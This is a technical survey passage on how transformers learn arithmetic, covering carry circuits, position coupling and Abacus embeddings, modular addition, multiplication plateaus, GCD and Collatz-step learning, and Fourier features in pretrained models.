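Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, examined a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer in the usual order. Its three attention heads look at three neighbouring columns. To produce the thousands digit, for example:

- one head adds the two thousands digits modulo 10;
- another determines whether the hundreds column makes a carry, totals exactly 9, or does neither;
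- the last determines whether the tens column makes a carry.

The MLP then has to combine ten, three and two possibilities, which makes 60 cases. Quirke and Barez think it stores an answer for each case, but they did not test this. They tested the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums without carries, disabling the first head in the list raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

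The circuit explains the network's errors. The network gets 45 + 55 right because the tens digits sum to 9 and the carry comes from the column immediately to their right. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens digits both sum to 9, and the carry comes from the units, which the heads for the thousands digit do not read. The network had a high loss on such sums, as the analysis predicted.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained networks with two to four layers on 5 to 15 digits. Early versions still failed on long chains, so they added many such sums to the training data. Of 46 networks for addition, subtraction or both, 29 then made fewer than ten errors per million questions. The accurate ones that could add all classify each column's carry as certain, impossible or undecided. For 4,997 + 5,003 this gives:

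| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 + 5 | 9 + 0 | 9 + 0 | 7 + 3 |
| Carry | undecided | undecided | undecided | certain |

To resolve an undecided column, the network copies the value of the next column to the right. Here it has to go all the way to the units, and the carry is then certain in every column. The network can do this before it writes the first digit, so it can write the correct answer in the usual order.

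The causal evidence is good for addition. In four networks that Quirke and colleagues studied closely, switching just the carry that decides a digit changed only that digit. In a five-digit network, they kept the 48 of 152 components that their account uses and replaced the others with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. A harsher replacement lowered the 94% to 62%, so their account of the circuit is probably incomplete. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) uses nearly the same division into digit sums and carries.

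Carry chains do not explain every error. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds that language models generally become less accurate as the numbers get longer, but that among sums of equal length, accuracy does not fall steadily as the carry chain gets longer.

### Lining up the columns

Longer numbers cause a different problem. In "128+367=", digits in the same column are four tokens apart, but in a sum of two four-digit numbers they are five apart. A network that has learned to attend four tokens back will add the wrong digits in the longer sum. With absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own vector, longer inputs also include positions whose vectors were never trained.

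Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, separated the effect of position from that of carrying. They trained transformers on numbers of up to five digits and padded every number to the longest test length, so the distance between the two numbers never changed. The networks predict all the answer digits at once, so the order in which digits are written doesn't matter. All of them reached 100% accuracy within the trained lengths. With absolute positions, the best got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. With relative positions, which encode the distance between two tokens, the best results were 99.9% at 10 digits, 98.3% at 15 and 21.3% at 20.

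They then removed the carries from the task, so that adding 99 and 35 gave 24. Networks with absolute positions still failed on longer numbers, while networks with relative positions still succeeded. The failing networks almost always predicted the five leftmost digits correctly, the positions they had trained on. These results are the clearest evidence that position was the main obstacle.

Carries did matter near the limit of what the relative-position networks could do. One network got 57% of 20-digit sums right, and nearly all its errors were in sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. A wrong answer usually had only a few wrong digits, but these were mostly the first or second, so the numerical error was large, at least 10¹⁸ for a 20-digit answer.

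Relative positions helped partly because the padding had already fixed the distance between columns. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) drops the padding and uses only the sum modulo 10 as the target, which depends only on the units digit of each number. Even on this simpler task, ordinary relative positions failed beyond the trained lengths, while a position code based on the distance from the start of the sequence and from the plus sign still worked.

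### Position coupling and Abacus embeddings

The direct remedy is to label each digit with its column. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, pad the shorter number with zeros, reverse the answer and give digits of the same column the same position number. The sum 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070, where the last 0 leaves room for a possible fourth digit. If the numbering starts at 6, the labels are:

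| Position number | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 |

To write the 7, the network needs the digits labelled 6, which are 6 and 0, and the carry from the digits labelled 7. Those digits total 9 and their answer digit is 0, so there is a carry, and 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. The next step applies the same rule one label lower. The rule does not depend on the length of the numbers.

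During training, the numbering starts from a random value, so short sums train all the position vectors, including those that only long sums need in testing. The largest position number still sets a hard limit on length.

Cho and colleagues trained one-layer networks on sums of up to 10, 20 or 30 digits. Median exact-match accuracy stayed above 95% up to 70, 135 and 200 digits respectively, and 200 was the longest length they could test in this experiment. Networks trained on sums of up to 160 digits reached 500 digits. However, they chose which saved version of each network to evaluate by its loss on 200-digit sums, so long sums influenced the result even though the networks never trained on them. Index hinting, an earlier method that writes the column labels into the text as extra tokens, failed completely from 70 digits on in their comparison.

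They also prove that one layer with two attention heads is enough. Given coupled positions and embeddings of dimension *d* ≥ 21, such a transformer can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(*d* − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A dimension of 37 is enough for 1,022 digits. The proof constructs the weights by hand: one head collects the digits to add, and the other collects what determines the carry. It doesn't guarantee that training will find these weights, but a trained two-head network showed strikingly similar attention patterns.

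A single layer without position information cannot do the task. It produces the same first answer digit for 12 + 34 as for 21 + 43, because the tokens before the equals sign differ only in order. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a network can get at most 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently developed nearly the same method, called Abacus embeddings. They write all three numbers with the units first and label each digit by its place in its own number, so the units digit gets 1, the tens digit 2 and so on. This aligns the columns without zero-padding. In training, they shift all the labels by a random amount, up to about 100.

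McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on sums of up to 20 digits and got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right. Changes to the architecture also helped. On sums beyond the trained lengths, with numbers of up to 100 digits, the standard architecture averaged 92.9% accuracy. The average rose to 99.1% when they fed the input into the network again at later layers and ran the same block of layers more than once. These networks handled sums six times as long as those in training, compared with 2.5 times for the best earlier methods.

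### Modulo 100 and modulo 101

A prime modulus is convenient when each residue is one token, because every nonzero frequency gives each residue a different phase. But when numbers are written in digits, moduli that divide a power of ten are more convenient.

The sum 11,234 + 15,678 = 26,912 is 12 modulo 100, and the last two digits of each number are enough to find this, since 34 + 78 = 112. Modulo 101, the sum is 46, and every digit contributes. Because 100 is congruent to −1 modulo 101, we can reduce each number by alternately adding and subtracting its pairs of digits from right to left, which gives 34 − 12 + 1 = 23 for the first number and 78 − 56 + 1 = 23 for the second.

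Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* that a network with absolute positions, trained only on *n*-digit numbers, learns to ignore all higher digits. With *n* = 4, it treats the sum above as 1,234 + 5,678. In ordinary addition it answers 6,912, which has all four digits right but is 20,000 too low. Ignoring the higher digits doesn't affect the answer modulo 100, but modulo 101 the network answers 44 instead of 46.

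For numbers that are long enough, this account predicts an accuracy of about

gcd(*p*, 10ⁿ)/*p*

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Xu and colleagues tested it with networks that trained on four-digit numbers and wrote their answers in reverse. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits | Prediction for long numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
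| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.5% | 100% |

The result for modulus 150 is the most convincing. The last four digits determine the answer modulo 50, which leaves three candidates modulo 150, and the network gets a third of the sums right. The account also explains the zero accuracy for modulus 101. Ignoring the leading digits leaves the answer unchanged only if those digits add up to a multiple of 101, but for two five-digit numbers they add up to at most 18.

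Jelassi and colleagues had already seen the contrast. Modulo 100, their networks with absolute positions got 73.3% of 10-digit sums right, although they got no ordinary sums right at that length, and networks with the best kind of relative positions got 100%. Modulo 101 and 128, none of their networks learned even the five-digit sums, with up to 14 layers. Xu and colleagues' networks learned the four-digit sums modulo 101 perfectly, so their failure with that modulus was clearly in extending to longer numbers. The two studies differ in the length of the training numbers, the amount of data and the way the network writes its answer, and neither isolates the cause.

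### Many numbers at once

Adding three or more numbers can produce carries greater than 1, and the network has to match each digit to its number as well as its column. In *Shattered Compositionality*, small transformers that added two, three or four numbers stayed mostly accurate on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, but their accuracy fell as the number of terms grew.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, have the network write down running totals, so it adds only two numbers at a time. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. Each digit has one label for its column and another that links its number to the running total reached by adding it.

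The networks were trained to add two to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. Their median exact-match accuracy was at least 90% for sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Networks that used running totals with other position methods failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits, so the running totals were not enough by themselves. The same combination of running totals and position method also worked for parity. The network wrote the parity of the bits so far after each bit, and it was nearly perfect on strings of up to 100 bits.

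### Training on its own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, reached 100-digit addition without column labels. Their six-layer transformer has no position embeddings, but it can still pick up some information about position because each token attends only to earlier ones. The proof about a single layer does not apply to this model because it has several layers.

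Researchers first trained a transformer on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits of every number written in reverse order. The model could then answer many 17-digit sums, so they had it answer 50,000 of them and added these answers to its training data without checking them. After 1,500 more training steps, they moved on to 18 digits, and so on. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits.

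This works only if the network gets almost all the slightly longer sums right. On harder tasks, such as multiplication, wrong answers entered the training data and errors accumulated from round to round, until Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length and by majority vote. This is also a weaker kind of length generalisation than that of Cho or McLeish and colleagues, because by the time the network adds 100-digit numbers, it has trained on its own answers to 99-digit sums.

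### Addition written directly into the weights

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as struggling with longer binary addition unless the input contains index hints. Its experiments train on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and test on sums of up to 60.

In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent designed attention heads and MLP units for addition and inserted them, without any training, into two small pretrained language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The agent could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits, but in all ten sessions the finished model got every test sum right at every length up to 30 digits. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the larger model on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits using LoRA, which trains a small set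 of added weights. The fine-tuned model got 91.5% of sums right at up to 12 digits, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and none of the longer sums.

The fine-tuning used little data by the standards of this field (McLeish and colleagues used 20 million examples), so its results are weak evidence of the best that training could do. The inserted circuits do show that a pretrained transformer with its usual position code can implement a method for long addition. However, they can fail when five to eight consecutive columns each total 9, which almost never happens in random test sums.

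### Knowledge of the task

All these successes depend on someone knowing how addition works. Reversing the answer puts its digits in the order in which carries are computed, and coupled positions identify the columns before training starts. Running totals reduce a long sum to steps the network can already do. Even self-improvement needs someone to decide which problems are one step harder. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this dependence for position coupling, which they chose to restrict to tasks with a known structure. They leave open how to find suitable position labels when the structure is hidden, as it is in most ordinary text.

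Abacus embeddings are easier to apply to general text, because a program can recognise digits wherever they appear. They also work alongside the position codes that language models use. But each digit's label gives its position from the start of the number, so it indicates place value only if the units come first. In normal writing, the 4 in 495 and the 4 in 4,950 would get the same label. McLeish and colleagues did not test the embeddings on natural-language tasks.

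Reversing the digits also has a drawback for models pretrained on ordinary text. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned such models on addition in 2023, the reversed format, which had helped so much in training from scratch, could lower accuracy by interfering with what the models had learned about normally written sums.

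## Multiplication, common divisors and Collatz steps: where next-token training stalls

Once a network has the digits in the right order and the columns lined up, each step of an addition needs only a few digits and a carry of 0 or 1, whereas each column of a multiplication needs several products and the carry can be much larger. Small transformers trained only on questions and answers, with cross-entropy, often learn the outer digits of a product but stall on the middle ones. They reach similar plateaus on greatest common divisors and on a calculation from the Collatz problem, where the base used to write the numbers largely determines how accurate they become.

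### The middle digits of a product

School multiplication of 47 by 86 goes as follows.

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 4,042. In each column, the digit to write is the running sum modulo 10, and the carry is the running sum divided by 10, rounded down.

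With two four-digit factors, the fourth column from the right has four partial products, and a carry can be as large as 35. Through the carries, each digit of the answer depends on every partial product in its own column and the columns to its right. A network that writes the units first can shorten this chain, because the digit it has just written narrows down the previous carry. Even so, the fourth digit requires nine partial products from three columns, whereas a step in addition requires at most five digits.

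### Training with steps that disappear

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. After 13 epochs, about 81% of the individual digits were right but only about 1% of the answers, and 60 epochs brought no improvement. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. (They also cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, so much larger models can get further.)

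The small network quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the other four. Once the easy digits were right, the training signal came only from those four, yet their losses stayed flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss.

The same architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first included written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360, followed by their sum, 408. After each epoch, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. So two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary training did not produce the needed weights. Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced this method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). An earlier technique,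 from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium on five-digit factors from 2% to 96% without written steps in the final answer.

Each written step has to be small enough for the network to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer network to write out partial products and then add up to nine of them in a single step. The network got no multi-digit products right. For 983 × 43, it wrote correct partial products but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Bai and colleagues' steps include a running total after each addition.

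### What the successful network does

To compare the two networks, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how the logits of each answer digit moved. The middle digits of the answer responded to all the digits they should depend on in the successful network, but only to some of them in the failed one. They also trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the entries in a network's internal vectors. The probes recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

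Its attention forms a kind of tree. In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits, usually one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at the current position. When the network writes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs required for that digit. A first-layer head outputs only a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, which identifies the pair but doesn't multiply the digits. A later step must compute the product, but Bai and colleagues, who call their analysis partial, do not trace it.

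The network represents the digits by waves, much as the modular networks represent residues. The digits form a pentagonal prism in the three directions along which the network's last hidden vectors vary most, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Each digit is directly opposite the one that differs from it by 5, as 4 is opposite 9. Six waves explain 99% of the variation in these vectors and 84% in the embeddings. The 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because the same six waves would explain more than half of the variation in ten random numbers.

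### The running-sum loss

Bai and colleagues then tested their diagnosis by adding a second loss. They attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum of each column. If *z*ₖ is the readout for column *k* and *ĉ*ₖ is the true running sum, the total loss is

cross-entropy + λ × the average of (*z*ₖ − *ĉ*ₖ)²

where the average runs over the eight columns and the two heads. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of products right without ever training on written steps. It still learned the outer digits first, but then worked its way inwards.

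This loss uses the numerical distance between running sums rather than between digits. In the tens column of 47 × 86, the running sum is 84 and the digit is 4. A network that omits the carry gets 80 and writes 0, while one that omits 7 × 8 gets 28 and writes 8. Both digits are off by 4, so a penalty on digit distance would be the same for both mistakes. The running sums are off by 4 and 56, so their squared errors differ by a factor of 196.

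A distance penalty on the answer scores how far a wrong digit is from the right one, whereas the running-sum loss trains the network to compute a quantity it needs to find the right digit. Like the loss on intermediate parities that Kim and Suzuki analysed, the running-sum loss has to be designed by someone who already knows the algorithm. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is specific to this task. They did not try a distance penalty on the digits, so their experiments give a reason to doubt that one would help but do not show that it would fail.

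### A space between the digits

Ordinary training can sometimes succeed at multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million products of four-digit numbers, without written steps or an extra loss. Three networks trained with a space between neighbouring digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right, while one trained without the spaces got 1%. The answers began with the most significant digit, which should make the task harder.

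Spaces between digits may help because a transformer predicts each digit from the vector at the preceding token. If that token is a digit, the vector has to represent it and also prepare the next one, whereas at a space it only has to prepare the next digit. But spaces also lengthen the sequence, which gives the network more positions to compute in, and Satariyan and colleagues have not separated these effects. They also trained the version without spaces only once. They used about twelve times as many examples as Bai and colleagues did, and chose them so that products with many carries were common.

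Inside the best network, the vectors at the spaces lie on a ring, ordered by the carry into the next column. To test whether the network uses this ordering, the researchers replaced the vector before one middle digit with the vector from another product that had a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same sum of partial products. When they made this swap after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. The effect was much weaker for some other columns, because the network first assembles the carry at a neighbouring position.

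The middle digits were again the last to be learned, so the spaces removed the plateau but left the order of difficulty unchanged.

### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that multiplication needs information from distant digits. Wei attributes the distance to writing the factors in a single line and expecting the answer after a fixed number of layers. When children multiply on a page, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

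Wei represents the multiplication of two binary numbers as a grid. The cell in row *i* and column *j* contains bit *i* of one factor times bit *j* of the other. Values then move diagonally towards the first column, so that products of equal place value meet in the same row. There, each cell keeps its remainder modulo 2 and passes the carry to the next row. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four cells contain 1, and the diagonals add up to 1, 2 and 1. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1, which raises the next cell to 2. That cell also becomes 0 and carries 1, so the result is 1001, or 9.

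A cellular automaton, which updates every cell by the same rule from its immediate neighbours, can carry out the whole procedure. Wei trained one with 321 parameters on factors of two to six bits. It then multiplied correctly in every test up to 4,096 bits, taking about as many steps as there are bits. This is far beyond any length generalisation transformers have shown on multiplication.

The result shows that the long-range dependency comes from the combination of layout and architecture. It is weaker as a criticism of earlier diagnoses of transformers, because the automaton gets a lot of help. The grid already contains all the partial products, and training supervises every step of the algorithm by providing the correct next grid for randomly chosen intermediate states. The automaton may also take thousands of steps, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token.

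Wei also trained small transformers, with 6,625 parameters, to perform the same update on the grid. They predicted single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to apply the update repeatedly. Wei attributes this failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid. Wei did not test large transformers or decimal numbers, and expects decimal numbers to need a more elaborate encoding.

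This argument doesn't undermine Bai and colleagues' finding, because it concerns transformers that read the factors in a line, as language models do. Both remedies give the network the intermediate results, one through the running sum and the other through the grid and its successive states.

### Common divisors and the last digits

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to predict it from pairs of numbers up to a million, written in various bases. In base 10, the network got 84.7% of random pairs right. But it could recognise only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100:

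1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100

All of these are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. For any other GCD, the network gave the largest number on the list that divides it. It almost always gave 5 for pairs whose GCD is 15, 8 for 24 and 1 for 21.

The last digits explain the list, because whether a decimal number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10 depends only on its last digit, and divisibility by 4, 20 or 25 depends on the last two. Divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on all the digits. In base 30, the last digit also shows whether a number is divisible by 3, and the network learned 27 GCDs. In base 31, which is prime, a final zero shows only that a number is divisible by 31, and the network learned just 1 and 31. It still got 61% of random pairs right, because 61% of pairs have no common divisor above 1. Model size made almost no difference. In base 30, accuracy was about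 93% both with fewer than 300,000 parameters and with 714 million.

With large bases, some networks later learned small primes that do not divide the base. In base 1000, the loss was flat for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. The network then went from 0.2% to 93% accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 within five epochs. This looks like grokking, except that every example was new, so the network had no fixed training set to fit first.

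Changing the training examples helped much more than changing the network. In uniform samples up to a million, 90% of numbers are above 100,000, so training rarely includes a pair like 6 and 9. Charton instead sampled numbers log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, and then made large GCDs more common. The table shows how many GCDs up to 100 the best network recognised.

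| Base | Uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers and GCDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 48 | 65 |
| 30 | 27 | 56 | 72 |
| 31 | 2 | 44 | 64 |
| 420 | 38 | 59 | 88 |

The best result with the third distribution was 91, in several bases above 1,000. As with the sparse sums of Saxena and colleagues, easy training examples improved accuracy on test pairs that were still uniform. Repeating examples also helped. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) got better results on GCDs and modular multiplication, for a fixed number of training steps, from a smaller set of repeated examples than from a larger set used once.

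When all GCDs were equally common in training, the base-10 network still grouped pairs by the factors of 2 and 5 in their GCD, but its prediction for each group kept changing. At one point it predicted 1 for every pair whose GCD is not divisible by 2 or 5. Two epochs later it predicted 73 for all of them, and accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 4%. Its numerical errors changed greatly even though it still distinguished the same groups.

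A distance penalty would not have taught the network what it was missing. The GCDs in that group (1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on up to 99) average 50, so a network that minimised squared error on the number would answer 50, which is wrong for every pair because none of these GCDs is divisible by 2 or 5.

### Collatz steps

The Collatz sequence halves a number if it is even and, if it is odd, triples it and adds 1. An odd number always gives an even result, so one can halve it straight away. According to a famous conjecture, every sequence eventually reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a longer jump, which they call the long Collatz step. Starting from an odd number *n*, apply (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halve until it is odd again. If the first loop runs *k* times and the second *k*′ times, the result is

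((3/2)ᵏ(*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*k*′

For example, 13 becomes 20, then 10, then 5, so *k* = 1 and *k*′ = 2.

The networks were trained on about 300 million examples with numbers up to a trillion, in every base from 2 to 57. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. In every base, accuracy rose in sudden steps to nearly the same levels, because the networks learned one pair of loop lengths after another.

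| Accuracy | Example bases | Loop lengths (*k*, *k*′) learned |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 37% | 11 | also (2, 1) |
| 55% | 5, 13 | also (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| 71% | 21, 27 | also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) |

Charton and Narayanan prove that the last *k* + *k*′ + 1 binary digits of *n* determine the two loop lengths. For instance, every number with *k* = *k*′ = 1 ends in 001, which is the ending of a quarter of all odd numbers. The networks were right on nearly all numbers whose endings they had learned and wrong on nearly all others.

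As with GCDs, in some bases the last digits contain the necessary information. In base 24, the last digit gives the last three binary digits, and the last two digits give the last six. In an odd base, a number is odd exactly when the sum of its digits is odd, so even determining whether it is odd requires all its digits. This is the parity problem, which is hard for transformers. Charton and Narayanan cannot explain how networks in odd bases learn any binary endings at all. The networks probably do not convert the whole number to binary, because separate networks trained on base conversion almost always failed unless one base was a multiple of the other.

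Rebalancing the data had helped with GCDs, but when Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in training, accuracy fell to nearly zero in odd bases and improved little or not at all in most even bases.

They also trained networks to predict only the two loop lengths, which the full answer depends on. This removes all the arithmetic, yet in most bases the networks did worse than on the full task. In base 46, accuracy was about 56%, compared with almost 90% for the full step. In odd bases, the networks always predicted (1, 1). That answer gets at least one of the two lengths right in 75% of cases, which may make it hard for training to move past it. Networks did reach 100% in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where the last digits directly give the binary ending, and nearly 100% in bases 24 and 48.

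### How the base changes the amount of data needed

On the long Collatz step, models remain far from full accuracy in some bases even with abundant data. For a single step (*n*/2 for even *n*, 3*n* + 1 for odd *n*), however, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) found in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* that models reached about 100% accuracy in every tested base, given enough examples. Reaching 90% within 30,000 training steps took about 400 examples in base 6 but about 6,000 in base 8.

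The difference comes from carries. Tripling a base-6 digit gives a number whose last base-6 digit is 0 or 3, so adding the incoming carry, which is at most 2, never causes another carry. In base 8, an incoming carry can cause another when the digit is 2 or 5, and this can continue through many columns. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted this ordering before training. The prediction also held for 5*n* + 1, where the easy bases were 10 and 20, the only tested bases divisible by 5.

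In this study, a linear probe could read *n* modulo 16 perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights when *n* was written in base 8, because the last two digits determine that remainder. A successful probe therefore does not show that training taught the network anything unless the same probe does worse on a control. Bai and colleagues had such a control in their failed network, and the running sum they probed for is harder to read from the input because it combines many digits.

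### Near misses and factors of two

The Collatz networks' mistakes also followed regular patterns. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another power of two times the right one. The network had done the first loop correctly but stopped halving too soon. The equivalent mistake for 13 would be answering 10 instead of 5. In base 24, 84% of wrong answers were within 1% of the right one, typically with the first and last digits correct but the middle ones wrong. These errors occurred when the first loop was long, and the network never got the exact answer when that loop repeated 11 or more times.

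Ranking these mistakes by numerical distance is misleading. An answer that is twice the correct value comes from an otherwise correct calculation that is missing one halving, while an answer within 1% can come from a network that has no exact method for that kind of number.

The same pattern appears in multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small pretrained language models on 16,991 products, the longest with a three-digit and a four-digit factor. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. A model can get this close with little more than the leading digits of the factors. For example, rounding 347 × 862 to 350 × 860 gives 301,000 instead of 299,114, which is only 0.6% too high but has every digit wrong.

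When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the right parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. If the right digit is 4, this model is much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5, although a distance penalty would favour 3 and 5. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, one of which was slightly more accurate overall, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models tested. The pattern may reflect a wave that separates even digits from odd ones, as in Bai and colleagues' prism, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internal representations.

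Nearness is a better sign of progress in Satariyan and colleagues' networks. The networks' remaining errors were almost always off by one in a middle digit, which fits a carry that is one too high or too low. A penalty that favours neighbouring digits would at least push predictions towards the correct digit, provided that it treats 9 and 0 as neighbours, since a carry that is one too high turns a 9 into a 0.

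## How pretrained language models represent and add numbers

Qwen3.5-2B often gets a digit's parity right even when the digit is wrong. Studies of addition in other pretrained models suggest how this can happen, because those models compute an answer's parity separately from its size. They use waves like those in the small modular networks, although ordinary addition never wraps around. The short waves determine only the last digit, so the models combine them with a rough estimate of the answer's size. Most of the evidence comes from models that represent every number up to several hundred as a single token, and from sums that fit into one token.

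### 15 + 93 in GPT-2-XL

The finding goes back to Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly.

To see how the prediction changed across layers, they applied the unembedding matrix to the vectors after earlier layers as well as the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was rarely right but often within 10 of the right one. They also applied the matrix to each layer's own contribution. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 raised the logits of numbers that agree with 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10. Most MLP layers also gave higher logits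 to numbers near 108.

A wave with period *T* that peaks at 108 gives each candidate *n* the score cos(2π(*n* − 108)/*T*). The table shows how such waves combine, with the simplifying assumption that all have height 1.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Sum of the three | Period 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00000 |
| 107 and 109 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.99993 |
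| 106 and 110 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.99971 |
| 103 and 113 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.99818 |
| 98 and 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.99271 |

The three short waves give every number ending in 8 a much higher score than its neighbours, but they give 98, 108 and 118 the same score. The long wave separates these three but barely separates 108 from 109, so on its own it would have to peak at almost exactly 108. Because the short waves determine the last digit, the long wave's peak can be off by nearly 5. If it peaks at 112, for example, 108 still scores highest, because it is 4 away and 118 is 6 away.

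Zhou and colleagues tested this division of labour by removing either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the layers' outputs and measuring accuracy again.

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing long waves from the MLP layers produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct, while removing short waves from the attention layers produced only errors smaller than 6.

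In this model, the MLP layers estimate the size of the answer and attention contributes most to the last digit. The MLP layers must also carry some of the short waves, since filtering both kinds of layer does much more damage than filtering attention alone. This division may not hold for other models, since the MLP layers in GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B also seem to do most of the periodic computation.

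### Training the same models from scratch

The number embeddings of GPT-2-XL and other pretrained models contain strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether these waves depend on pretraining, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the addition questions alone. This model developed no such waves. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were off by at most 2.

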